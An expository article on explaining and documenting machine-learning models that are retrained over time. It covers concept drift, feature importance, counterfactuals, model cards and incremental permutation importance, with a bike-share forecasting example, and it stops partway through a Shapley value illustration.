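# Explaining and documenting models that change over time

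## Models that change after release, and the terms used to describe them

A machine-learning model is a function that a developer fits to past data and uses to predict outcomes from new inputs. Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests it, writes down what it is for, and often explains which inputs matter most to its predictions. This work describes the model as it was at release. Many models change afterwards because developers retrain them as new data arrive and offer the new version under the same name. Users may then rely on a version that nobody has tested or explained.

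Developers retrain models because the conditions behind the data change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) points out that malware classifiers are especially prone to losing accuracy because attackers keep modifying malware to escape detection. *Forgetful Forests* (Yuan, Sun and Shasha, 2022) mentions inflation, variants of epidemics and market forecasting as cases where the right answer for the same inputs changes over time. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best retraining schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future.

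To illustrate the terms, suppose that the operator of a city's bike-share scheme has a model that forecasts how many bikes riders will take from each station the next day. The model's inputs include the weather, the weekday and the station's location. The operator trained the model on two years of rides before release, and retrains it every night with that day's rides added to the training data. When the forecast for a station reaches 40 bikes, a van brings extra ones.

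Each fixed state of such a model is a model version. The version at release is f_0, the version after the first night's retraining is f_1, and the version in use at time t is f_t. The sequence f_0, f_1, ..., f_t, offered under one name, is a model series.

### Fixed, retrained and continuously updated models

Some models never change after release. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online machine-learning textbook, gives the example of a cat detector in a cat flap, which nobody updates after it is installed. If the bike-share operator had stopped at f_0, the same formula would keep forecasting from weather and weekday while the city changed. The forecasts might get steadily worse, but a correct explanation of how the formula works would stay correct.

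Other developers retrain at intervals, as the bike-share operator does. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, calls periodic retraining the de facto industrial standard. The main alternative is to retrain only when a detector signals that the data have changed. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared both approaches with no retraining, using four types of classifier and 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining on a signal gave much better accuracy than not retraining and slightly worse accuracy than retraining on a schedule, but it required fewer new models than the schedule did. Only a schedule lets whoever writes the documentation know the dates of new versions in advance.

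In Dasari's formulation, a retraining that starts at time t takes effect at t + T_retrain + T_deploy, where T_retrain is the time for training and T_deploy is the time for deployment. The old version keeps making predictions until then, so f_t has to mean the version in use at time t, which may not be the newest.

Some models change with every observation. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) write this step as f_t → f_{t+1} in *iPDP*. When a new input x_t arrives with its outcome y_t, the learning algorithm adjusts the model slightly, for instance by a single gradient step (a small change to the parameters in the direction that reduces the error). Traditionally, the algorithm uses each observation once and does not keep the full record. If the bike-share operator updated its model this way, with 200 stations each reporting one count a day, the series would grow by 73,000 versions a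 year, too many to document separately.

A data stream is a sequence of observations that arrive one after another and can be used to update a model. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, complain that researchers often treat updating after every observation as mandatory and storing data as taboo, when neither follows from the data arriving in a stream. Retraining a model every night on stored rides is a reasonable way to use a stream.

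How a model updates can matter more than when its developer retrains it. Dasari ran 3,933 simulations on one synthetic and two real data sets, comparing three retraining policies with no retraining. When the model also updated after each observation, none of 54 paired comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of policy made a difference of 15 to 55 percentage points in accuracy after the change. The result covers one simple linear model that received every true outcome immediately. A bike-share operator comes fairly close to having outcomes that quickly, since it has yesterday's counts by morning, but a malware analyst usually does not.

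### Concept drift

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome, here the number of bikes taken. Their joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of the two, such as a wet Tuesday at the harbour station with 30 bikes taken. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define concept drift between times t and u as any change in this distribution:

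P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y)

The joint distribution is the product P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. Either factor can change while the other stays the same.

Some writers use the term more narrowly. Dasari reserves "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies models of student learning, does too, but adds the condition that P(X) stays the same. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) notes that others call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift" or "data drift". A claim that a method "handles concept drift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the distribution has changed.

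**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a rainy spring gives the forecaster more wet days than before, but riders respond to a wet day as they always did. The old model remains right in theory, but it may have been trained on too few such inputs to have learned the relation well. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates the danger with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. A large shift in the inputs need not do harm, however. Dasari examined a set of 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 input variables had shifted between the first half and the second, and found that accuracy fell inconsistently or not at all.

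A **change in outcome frequency** is a change in P(Y). The usual example is a disease outbreak. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a classifier that diagnoses a disease from symptoms. Cases surge but the disease produces the same symptoms as before, so P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. This is called label shift. Suppose that 80% of people with the disease have a cough, and 10% of people without it do. If 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with a cough has it with probability 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. If 10% of patients have the disease, that probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. P(Y|X) has changed a great deal even though P(X|Y) is the same. Webb and colleagues point out more generally that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too.

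*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) links label shift to problems where the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the outcome. The bike forecaster falls under covariate shift by that rule, since rain keeps riders at home and riders don't affect rain. Webb and colleagues doubt that the rule helps much, because in many real tasks some inputs cause the outcome and others result from it.

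A **change in P(Y|X)** means that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. Webb and colleagues give the example of tax law: after a reform, a taxpayer with the same attributes may no longer count as compliant. In the bike-share city, a new metro line could have this effect, reducing the number of riders at the harbour on a dry Tuesday from 45 to 25. The model itself can also cause such a change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender that learns from its model that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords, and the shoes no longer help predict repayment.

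This kind of drift, a change in P(Y|X), is the hardest to notice from the inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically need to know outcomes to detect it, whereas they can detect a change in P(X) without them. Until the day's counts come in, a dry Tuesday after the metro opens looks the same as one before it opened.

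Any of these changes can be **sudden or gradual**. Webb and colleagues contrast a market crash, when share prices follow a new pattern almost at once, with a recession, when they move slowly over a long period. For the bike-share operator, doubling the fare on 1 March would cause sudden drift, and a slow spread of working from home would cause gradual drift. Some authors, such as Cerqueira and colleagues, divide slow changes into gradual drift, where the old and new distributions coexist for a while and the new one supplies a growing share of the observations, and incremental drift, where a single distribution evolves continuously.

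Researchers disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. Webb and colleagues count it as cyclical drift. Read and Žliobaitė hold that drift must be unforeseeable, so hot summers and cold winters are part of the concept. Seasonal change counts under the definition above because the distribution in January differs from the one in July. But the label should matter less to the operator than whether the training data include a winter. Those for f_0 cover two winters. A rival scheme that released its forecaster after a single summer would have trouble in December under either definition.

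### Explanations and model cards

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online book on interpretability, calls an explanation global if it concerns a whole model and local if it concerns one prediction. A global explanation of the bike forecaster might be that, on average across many days and stations, its forecasts rise with temperature up to about 28 degrees and then fall. A local explanation might cover why the forecast for the harbour station on Saturday was 52. Many methods of both kinds don't use the model's internals, so they work on any type of model and any version of it. They alter some inputs, record how the predictions change and aggregate the results. The resulting explanations are estimates, and their fidelity, meaning how accurately they describe what the model does, can be high or low.

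**Feature importance** is a score for how much a model's accuracy depends on one input variable. A common way to compute it is to shuffle that variable's values and run the model again. For example, the operator could randomly reassign the rainfall figures in a table of past days and leave everything else unchanged. If the forecaster's average error rises from 6 bikes to 11, rainfall is important to the model. If the error stays at 6, rainfall is not important. The score depends on the data as well as the model, so it can change even when the model is fixed. In a month without rain, shuffling the rainfall figures has no effect.

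A **counterfactual explanation** is a small change to an input that would have given a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) defines it formally for a classifier f. Given an input x_0 with prediction f(x_0) = c, and a different result c' that a person would prefer, the explanation is a point x' close to x_0 with f(x') = c'. It should also be plausible, which rules out snow at 30 degrees. If the forecast for a station is 37 bikes and so no van comes, a counterfactual explanation might be that with a temperature three degrees higher, the forecast would have been 41 and the van would have come. This is true of the version that made the forecast, but after another night's retraining, the same three degrees might raise the forecast only to 39.

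A **model card** is a short document that a developer publishes with a model so that others can judge whether to use it. It includes test results and the intended use, meaning the purposes, users and conditions for which the developer offers the model. Suppose the bike-share operator wrote a card for f_0 that gave an average error of 6 bikes per station per day. A year later, after the operator has retrained the model 365 times, that figure may still be about right or may be badly wrong, and a reader of the card cannot tell which.

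Anyone who runs or relies on a model series therefore faces three questions. What does it mean to explain a model that keeps changing, when each explanation describes one version and the next may behave differently? How should the developer specify the model's intended users, its permitted uses, and the places and times for which its stated performance holds? And how can someone check whether the model applies in a new context, such as a second city, or the same city after the metro opens?

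## What there is to explain when a model keeps changing

Suppose that on Saturday 16 May the bike-share operator's version f_140 forecasts 37 bikes for the harbour station. This is below the threshold of 40, so no van comes, and the station is empty by noon. In July a new metro line opens. In September, when f_260 is in use, a rider who was at the harbour that Saturday asks the operator to explain the forecaster. There are at least four things the rider could want to know:

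- how the forecaster works now
- why no van came on that Saturday in May
- what f_260 does differently from f_140
- what changed in the city to make the forecaster change

An operator that keeps only the newest version can explain how the forecaster works now, but will struggle with the rest.

### Which records each explanation needs

To explain the current version, the operator needs f_260 and a set of inputs to run it on. For feature importance, the operator also needs the true outcomes, because the score measures a loss of accuracy. The data should be recent, because rides from two years ago would show how much f_260 depends on rainfall in the weather of that time.

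To explain the decision in May, the operator needs f_140 and the inputs it received. These include the temperature predicted for that Saturday, which may differ from the temperature measured later. The operator also needs the rule for sending vans that applied in May. If it has since lowered the threshold to 35, a forecast of 37 now brings a van, and the decision in May looks like a mistake when judged by today's rule. An operator that overwrote f_140 might be able to rebuild it from the stored rides if it also kept the training code, the settings and any random seeds. An operator that discards each observation after updating its model on it can't rebuild the model this way.

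To explain the difference between two versions, the operator needs both of them and one set of inputs to run through both. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, recommend explaining the difference directly when a model changes only slightly, since a user who understands the old version then has less to learn. They measure the size of a change by the expected discrepancy between a reference version f_r and the current version f_t:

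Δ(f_r, f_t) = ∫ |f_t(x) − f_r(x)| p(x) dx

This is the average gap between the two versions' predictions, where p(x) is how often each input occurs. The average depends on the choice of p(x). If the predictions of f_140 and f_260 differ only on snowy days, the average gap is zero on September's inputs and may be several bikes on January's.

The change in the city is harder to explain, because neither version contains the metro. The operator can run both versions on the same inputs and find that the forecast for a dry Tuesday at the harbour has fallen from 45 to 25, but this doesn't show why. To find the reason, the operator needs ride and weather data from before and after July, some knowledge of the city, and a log of when each version went into use and which data and code went into it. The log matters because a model can change for reasons unrelated to the world. For example, the operator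 might have fixed a bug in July. The world can also change before the model does. On the metro's first morning, the operator is still using a version trained before the line opened. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) accordingly treat explaining drift as a separate task, in which the aim is to describe a change of distribution in terms people can understand. They write that researchers had hardly considered this task.

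### Whether retraining voids an explanation

Research on data streams often takes for granted that explanations have to change whenever models do. According to *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (2022), drift forces developers to keep updating a model, and so "its explanation must also be updated". Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. An explanation describes a particular model.
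2. Retraining replaces that model with another one.
3. Therefore, retraining voids the explanation.

Most explanations describe a particular model. The three extra degrees that would have raised f_140's forecast to 41 may not do the same for f_260's. But some explanations cover many models at once. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given class whose expected loss is at most a tolerance ε above that of a reference model. Suppose the loss is the average error in bikes, the reference forecaster has an error of 6, and ε is 0.5. The set then contains every forecaster in the class with an error of up to 6.5. If shuffling the rainfall figures adds at least 3 bikes to the error of every forecaster in the set, this will still be true after a night's retraining, as long as the new version falls within the set. The explanation would therefore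 still hold despite chance differences in training, such as a different random seed. It would be less useful against drift, because the expected loss is calculated for one population, and after the metro opens the set contains different models.

To say that retraining replaces a model is ambiguous, because retraining nearly always produces new parameters but may leave the function from inputs to predictions unchanged. Muschalik and colleagues call a change in a model's representation syntactic and a change in the function semantic. For example, a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, may have entirely different questions after retraining and still give the same answer for every input. An explanation of the tree's behaviour would remain correct, but one that listed its questions would not.

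If every forecast changes, but by no more than 0.2 bikes, most explanations stay roughly right. The counterfactual explanation above still holds too, since a forecast of 41 can drop only to 40.8, which still brings a van. But methods for finding counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that makes a difference, which leads to a forecast only just above 40, and a slight drop could then mean no van. Counterfactual explanations are therefore especially fragile, and they become more fragile as methods get better at finding small changes.

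An explanation of a past decision remains true even if f_260 behaves very differently from f_140. The explanation of why no van came on 16 May is still true in September, but it may no longer be useful as advice. A rider who remembers it as "a van comes when it's three degrees warmer" could expect a van that doesn't come.

Georgiades (2026), in *IoXT*, gives a similar example from networks of sensors and machines. A sensor measures the temperature, a model and a control rule choose a fan speed, and the fan then changes the temperature. If someone has since recalibrated the sensor or retrained the model, the system's present state may not explain what the fan did last month. Georgiades concludes that a timestamp is "part of the explanation". At the harbour station, the explanation would begin "On 16 May, f_140 forecast 37 bikes". This seems right, but a date is only useful if the operator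 can use it to find that day's model version, inputs and van rule. Georgiades also warns that if a system never recorded such links, nobody can recreate them with certainty after an accident.

After a model is retrained, an explanation of the old version is unverified for the new one. Anyone who wants to rely on it should first measure how much fidelity, if any, it has lost.

### An importance score can change while the model stays the same

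An explanation based on feature importance can become outdated even if nobody retrains the model, because the scores also depend on the data.

Let the outcome be y = x1 + x2 and the model h = x1 + x2, so that the model is exactly right. Both features have a variance of 1. Shuffling x2 in effect replaces it with an independent draw x2' from the same distribution. The model now predicts x1 + x2', so it is wrong by x2 − x2'. Its average squared error is

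E[(x2 − x2')²] = Var(x2) + Var(x2') = 2 Var(x2)

Before the shuffle the error was zero, so the importance of x2 is twice its variance, or 2. Now suppose the variance of x2 rises to 4. Its importance rises to 8 while the importance of x1 stays at 2, so two features that were equally important now differ by a factor of four. This is pure covariate shift, because h has not changed and y still depends on x1 and x2 exactly as before.

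Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) prove the general result in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. If the expected outcome is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and the model has learned it exactly, then a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term. They add that this result depends strongly on the additive structure. The size of the jump also depends on the error measure. With absolute instead of squared error, doubling the spread of x2 would double x2's importance instead of quadrupling it.

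Each score is correct for the data of its time. Someone who wants to know about the formula itself can instead ask, for example, how the prediction changes when x2 goes up by one. The prediction also goes up by one, whatever the variance.

Importance scores can also stay the same when the model changes. Suppose the world changes so that y = x1 − x2, and the retrained model is again exactly right. Shuffling x2 still produces an average squared error of 2 Var(x2), so the importance of x2 is the same as before, although its effect is now the opposite. An operator who watched only importance scores would miss this change, but would see one in the first case, where the model stayed the same.

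In *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish two ways of drawing the replacement values when shuffling a feature. Drawing them from the feature's overall distribution highlights the structure of the model, while drawing them to fit the other features brings the data distribution into the explanation. The example above draws from the overall distribution and the score still quadruples, so even this method does not keep the data out of the score.

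### Two decision trees trained on halves of the same data

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give an example of what retraining does to explanations. REASONX is a tool that answers questions about decision trees by treating each path through a tree as a set of inequalities. State and colleagues split the Adult Income data, a collection of US census records, into two equal halves and trained a tree on each to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used the same settings for both trees, allowing at most three questions on any path, and treated the two trees as versions of a model before and after retraining.

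They then asked for explanations of both trees' predictions for the same 61-year-old man. Both trees predicted that he earns $50,000 or less. The counterfactual explanations could not change his race, sex or type of employer, or lower his age or education.

| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rule behind the prediction | Capital gain up to 5,095.5, education level up to 12.5, age over 30.5 | Capital gain up to 5,119.0, education level up to 12.5, age over 30.5 |
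| Capital gains that would change it | Above 5,095.5 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5 | Above 5,119.0 and up to 5,316.5, or above 7,073.5 |
| Smallest gain that would change it | 5,095.51 | 5,119.01 |

Most of the explanation is unchanged, since both trees use the same three features and the same limits on education and age. But the counterfactual explanation from the first tree, a capital gain of 5,095.51, fails under the second. If the trees were used to decide on loan applications and the man had acted on that explanation, he would have been refused again. State and colleagues mention that Ferrario and Loi call such cases "unfortunate counterfactual events".

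REASONX can also find changes that work under both trees. In this example, they are the same as the changes for the second tree, which has stricter limits. A lender could use this to give safer advice, but only about model versions it already has, since the tool offers no guarantee about future ones. The demonstration covers one man and two very small trees. The halves also come from a single data set, so the demonstration illustrates a small change on retraining and provides little evidence about how well explanations hold up when the world has changed a lot.

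### Whether explanations should change smoothly

If two versions are nearly the same, it seems reasonable to want nearly the same explanations. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, make this one of four axioms for reliable explanations, under the name of model-evolution consistency. Let E_t(x) be the explanation of the prediction for input x, written as a list with one score per feature, and let E_{t+Δ}(x) be the explanation after a small update. If d is the distance between the two lists, the method's score for consistency is

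1 / (1 + d(E_t(x), E_{t+Δ}(x)))

The score is 1 if the explanation stays exactly the same, and it approaches 0 as the explanations move apart.

When Sengupta and colleagues introduce the axiom, they have in mind updates that hardly alter the model's predictions, but their formal definition limits how far the parameters move. In a model with sharp thresholds, a small change in a parameter can reverse a prediction. Suppose the man above had a capital gain of 5,100. The first tree would predict that he earns more than $50,000, because his gain is above its threshold of 5,095.5. The second would predict that he earns $50,000 or less, because its threshold is 5,119.0. The threshold has moved by less than half a percent, but an accurate explanation has to change from why his predicted income is high to why it is low. A method that gave the same explanation both times would get a perfect score and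 be wrong at least once. Smaller updates don't solve the problem, because the prediction would still flip if the threshold moved from 5,099.99 to 5,100.01.

Sengupta and colleagues could reply that their theory isn't meant for such models. It assumes that a model's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input, which rules out decision trees. They also accept that explanations may change abruptly at "genuine structural changes", although they write this about time series. The axiom looks sound if restricted to updates that barely change the predictions at and around the input being explained. Similar overall accuracy is not enough, since two versions can agree about almost everyone and still disagree about the person asking for an explanation.

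A method can also satisfy the axiom by giving the same explanation every time, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their tests, on stability over time, a constant explanation got the maximum score of 1. But the features it picked out were useless for predicting the outcome, with an R² of about zero (R² is the share of the outcome's variation that a prediction accounts for). An explanation method based on the model's gradients scored only 0.21 for stability but reached an R² of 0.87. So a high stability score is not by itself a reason to trust a method.

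### Tracking data, model and explanations together

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, August 2026) argues for tracking the data, the model and the explanations together as all three change. Explanation methods designed for a fixed model can give outdated or misleading results on a changing one, and the cause of a change is often unclear from the explanations alone.

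This account draws on experiments in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025). They generated artificial data in clusters, altered the data in a known way and retrained a classifier. For the data, they compared each feature's mean within each class before and after the change. For the model, they compared the two versions' predictions. For the explanations, they used group counterfactuals. A group counterfactual is a single change to the features that flips the prediction for most or all of a cluster.

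In one experiment, two clusters swapped class labels while the inputs stayed the same, so only P(Y|X) changed. The average difference between the versions' predictions was about 0.5 overall and 1.0, the maximum, in those two clusters. The counterfactuals correctly reversed direction, and a method that kept its explanations smooth would have hidden the change. In another experiment, which combined several changes, the average difference was only 0.1 overall but 0.32 in one cluster, which suggests that an average over all inputs can hide a considerable local change.

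In one experiment, a cluster vanished from the data. The retrained classifier made almost exactly the same predictions as the old one, but the counterfactuals for the remaining clusters shifted moderately. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's counterfactual logic had changed in a way that didn't show up in its predictions. They may be right, because retraining can move the boundary between two classes through a region with no data, where comparing predictions on the data can't detect the change. However, their algorithm gives priority to counterfactuals that lie where data are plentiful, so removing a cluster might shift the counterfactuals even if the classifier stayed the same. One could test this by recomputing the old classifier's counterfactuals on the new data.

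The same approach would help with h = x1 + x2. The importance of x2 has risen from 2 to 8 while the predictions for any given input are unchanged, so the data must have changed. But the operator would have to track the right statistics. If the variance of x2 rises while its mean stays the same, a comparison of means, like the one in these experiments, would not detect the change.

All of this evidence comes from artificial data with clear clusters, and Stępka and Stefanowski expect their method to do worse without them. Stefanowski adds that existing measures of explanation quality apply to a single point in time, so researchers still lack a good way to judge whether a sequence of explanations keeps up with a changing model.

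## Keeping feature importance up to date on a data stream

Tracking importance scores while a model changes means computing them repeatedly. This is difficult for permutation importance, the shuffling method, because it assumes a complete data set and a model that stays the same. In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers in Bielefeld and Munich published three methods that adjust an explanation slightly with each new observation. iPFI does this for permutation importance, iSAGE for scores that divide a model's accuracy among its features, and iPDP for curves that show how predictions vary with one feature.

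### What shuffling requires

The permutation importance of feature j for a model f is

I_j(f) = E|f(X_1, …, X_j′, …, X_d) − Y| − E|f(X_1, …, X_j, …, X_d) − Y|

where X_j′ is an independent draw from the distribution of feature j, and the other features keep their real values. In words, it is the average error with feature j scrambled, minus the ordinary average error.

Shuffling N stored rows gives an estimate of this score, but each value has a 1 in N chance of staying in its own row, where it adds nothing to the error. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) prove in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* that this makes the estimate slightly too low on average, and that multiplying it by N/(N − 1) corrects the bias exactly. The correction is 11% for 10 rows and 0.1% for 1,000, so it matters mainly when comparing scores from samples of very different sizes.

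Now suppose the bike-share operator starts updating its forecaster after every observation, 200 times a day. A full shuffle is impossible, because it might give today's row a value from a row that hasn't arrived yet. The operator could shuffle only the last 30 days, or 6,000 rows. With ten features, it would need 66,000 predictions to score one version, and 4.8 billion to score a year's 73,000 versions. It would also judge the newest version on old outcomes. In the week after the metro opens, most of the 6,000 rows describe a city without a metro, and the forecaster may be wrong about them even before shuffling. Scoring one version a month would take little compute, but the scores would be out of date for most of the month.

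An operator that retrains nightly and keeps its data can more easily keep feature importance up to date, since making 66,000 predictions a night takes little compute for most models. The incremental methods are more useful when the model changes too often for this or the operator cannot store the stream.

### One swap per observation

iPFI replaces the shuffle with a single swap. When the input x_t and its outcome y_t have arrived, the operator does the following for each feature j:

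1. Take the forecast f_t(x_t) and measure its error.
2. Replace the value of feature j with one from an earlier observation, leave the other features alone, and run f_t again.
3. Subtract the ordinary error from the error after the swap. Call the result λ_t.
4. Update the score: estimate_t = (1 − a) estimate_(t−1) + a λ_t, where a is a number between 0 and 1.

After this, the model learns from the observation and becomes f_{t+1}.

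Suppose the forecast for the harbour on a dry Tuesday is 44 bikes and riders take 45, so the error is 1. The operator swaps in 12 mm of rain from an earlier day. The forecast drops to 30 and the error rises to 15, so λ_t is 14. If rainfall's score was 5 and a is 0.01, the new score is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 14 = 5.09. The score needs the smoothing in step 4 to be usable, because a single λ_t is very noisy and can be negative when the swapped-in rainfall happens to improve the forecast.

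With ten features, this takes 11 predictions per observation, or about 800,000 a year. The journal version, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), *Incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI)*, emphasises that memory use stays constant however long the stream runs. In their experiments, the group averaged ten parallel runs with different random swaps, which reduces the noise but takes ten times as much computation.

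### How fast the score should react

The smoothing parameter a determines how quickly old terms lose their influence. The term from k observations ago has weight a(1 − a)^k. Fumagalli and colleagues use a standard formula to convert between a and a window of N observations:

a = 2/(N + 1)

This gives the data in the smoothed score the same average age as in a plain average of the last N terms, because (1 − a)/a = (N − 1)/2. If the terms are independent, the two scores also have the same variance, which is a/(2 − a) = 1/N times that of a single term.

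Take the earlier example of y = x1 + x2, where the importance of x2 under squared error jumps from 2 to 8 when its variance rises from 1 to 4. If the new terms average 8 from the moment of the jump, the expected score after k observations is

8 − 6(1 − a)^k

It covers half the gap when (1 − a)^k = 1/2. If x2 is normally distributed, a single term has a standard deviation of about 11.3 after the jump, which gives the noise in the last column.

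| a | Equivalent window N | Observations to cover half the gap | Observations to cover 90% | Standard deviation of the score around 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 7 | 22 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 69 | 230 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 693 | 2,302 | 0.25 |

At a = 0.1, the score reacts within a few observations, but it often falls below 6 or rises above 10 even when nothing is changing. At a = 0.001, it is steady but takes about 700 observations to move halfway to a new value.

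Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments, and recommend choosing a separately for each task. The bike-share operator should choose a by the number of days it covers. With 200 observations a day, a = 0.01 corresponds to a window of one day, so the score for rainfall would depend heavily on whether it rained yesterday. Even a = 0.001 covers only ten days. The noise would also be worse than in the table, because all the stations share the same weather, so their terms are not independent.

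### Where the replacement values come from

The operator must also choose which earlier observation supplies the swapped value. **Uniform sampling** gives every past observation the same chance. **Geometric sampling** keeps a reservoir of L observations, and each new observation replaces a randomly chosen one. After k new observations, a fraction (1 − 1/L)^k of the old reservoir remains, so the reservoir holds mostly recent values.

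With uniform sampling, many replacement values still come from the old distribution after a change, whereas the calculation above assumed that they all came from the new one straight away. Suppose the variance of x2 rises from 1 to 4 after 10,000 observations while its mean stays the same. Swapping an old value into a new observation gives an average squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, instead of the 8 that a new value would give. After 1,000 more observations, ten in eleven replacement values are still old, and the average term is only about 5.3. No choice of a can fix this, because the terms themselves are wrong. With a reservoir of 100, hardly any old values would be left by then.

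If the mean of x2 also moves, the estimate of its importance becomes far too high instead. A shift of 10 adds 100 to the squared error of every swap with an old value.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on *elec2*, a stream of 45,312 records from the New South Wales electricity market, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. After 20,000 records, they swapped the values of the most important feature with those of another feature. They recomputed ordinary permutation importance at intervals as a reference, and summed the estimates' differences from it over all features. Before the swap, the median difference was about 0.04 with either kind of sampling. Afterwards it was still 0.04 with geometric sampling but 0.35 with uniform sampling. On an artificial stream where P(Y|X) changed but the inputs kept their distribution, the two kinds of sampling did equally well.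 Fumagalli and colleagues recommend geometric sampling when the inputs may drift, and accept uniform sampling when they don't.

A reservoir can also be too small. If the bike-share operator kept 100 observations, about 87% of them would come from the current day once it had processed all 200 stations. Most swaps would replace the day's rainfall with the same value, so rainfall would look unimportant. A reservoir of 6,000 would hold weather data from several weeks.

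### What the proofs cover

Fumagalli and colleagues prove their results for the expected score, which is the average over all the random swaps the method could have made. They assume that the observations are independent and come from a single, unchanging distribution.

If the model doesn't change either and the score starts from zero, the expected score after n terms is (1 − (1 − a)^n) times the true importance. At a = 0.01, that is 63% of the true importance after 100 terms and over 99% after 500. If the score starts from the first term instead, as in the paper's definition, the weights add up to one and there is no such bias.

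In the long run, the variance is also bounded, at most of order −a log(a) for uniform sampling and of order a + 1/L for geometric sampling. The 1/L term appears because a short reservoir keeps reusing the same few values, so reducing a can't remove all the noise.

For a changing model, the theorem limits the bias to δ + δ_j, plus a term that vanishes over time. δ is an upper limit on the average gap between the predictions of the current version and those of any earlier one, and δ_j is the same limit for inputs with feature j swapped. This limit is reassuring when the model is settling down, but of little use after a big change. If the forecasts of some earlier version differ from the current ones by 10 bikes on average, the theorem allows an error of about 20 bikes in a score that may be only 5. The theorem also assumes that the distribution doesn't change, so it doesn't cover concept drift.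 The evidence that iPFI works under drift therefore comes from experiments.

### Importance that shifts while accuracy does not

When the model was fixed, iPFI gave scores close to those of the ordinary method. Fumagalli and colleagues compared the two on five data sets, using a neural network for one and boosted decision trees for the others. With scores scaled to between 0 and 1, the differences summed over all features had a median between 0.01 and 0.13.

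Fumagalli and colleagues then trained an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that replaces outdated trees as data arrive, on 20,000 artificial loan applications. Halfway through, the rule for classifying applicants switched from salary and age to education and age. The iPFI scores followed the switch and stayed close to the scores recomputed at intervals, with a median summed difference of 0.07 before the switch and 0.02 after. Their claim that iPFI detects such shifts instantly is a bit generous, since at the setting they used, a = 0.001, the score needs about 700 observations to cover half of a jump, and the forest also needs time to learn the new rule.

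The *elec2* stream also has a drift of its own, during which feature importance changed but the forest's performance did not visibly change. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, trace the drift to one feature, *vicprice*, the electricity price in neighbouring Victoria. It is zero in roughly the first 20,000 records and takes real values after that. While it is always zero, its permutation importance is also zero, because shuffling identical values changes nothing. The forest starts to use the feature once real prices appear.

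A model can stay equally accurate while shifting its reliance from one feature to another with similar information, which may have happened here. Documentation from the early period that listed *vicprice* as irrelevant would have become wrong, and someone monitoring only accuracy would have had no reason to revise it. The example has limits, though, because the lack of change in performance was judged from a graph, and a long run of zeros looks more like a gap in the records than a change in the electricity market.

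### Sharing out the model's accuracy

The permutation scores of a model's features don't add up to a meaningful total. In one version of the artificial loan task, an applicant belongs to class A if their salary falls in a band that depends on their age: $50,000 to $100,000 for those under 40, $75,000 to $125,000 for those from 40 up to 60, and $25,000 to $75,000 for those 60 and over. Salaries are spread evenly between $20,000 and $150,000. For a perfect classifier, Fumagalli and colleagues calculate an importance of 0.47 for salary and 0.34 for age. Always guessing the more common class would be wrong only 38% of the time, so the two features together can reduce the error rate by only 0.38. Their scores add up to more than twice that because losing either feature removes most of the benefit of the other.

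Shapley values, an idea from game theory, avoid this double counting. The starting point is the loss (the average error, by whatever measure) from always predicting the mean. One then reveals the features in some order and records how much the loss falls each time. A feature's score is its average contribution over all possible orders. Suppose the bike forecaster had two features, with these errors:

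- 15 bikes with neither feature
- 10 with rainfall only
- 9 with temperature only
- 6 with both

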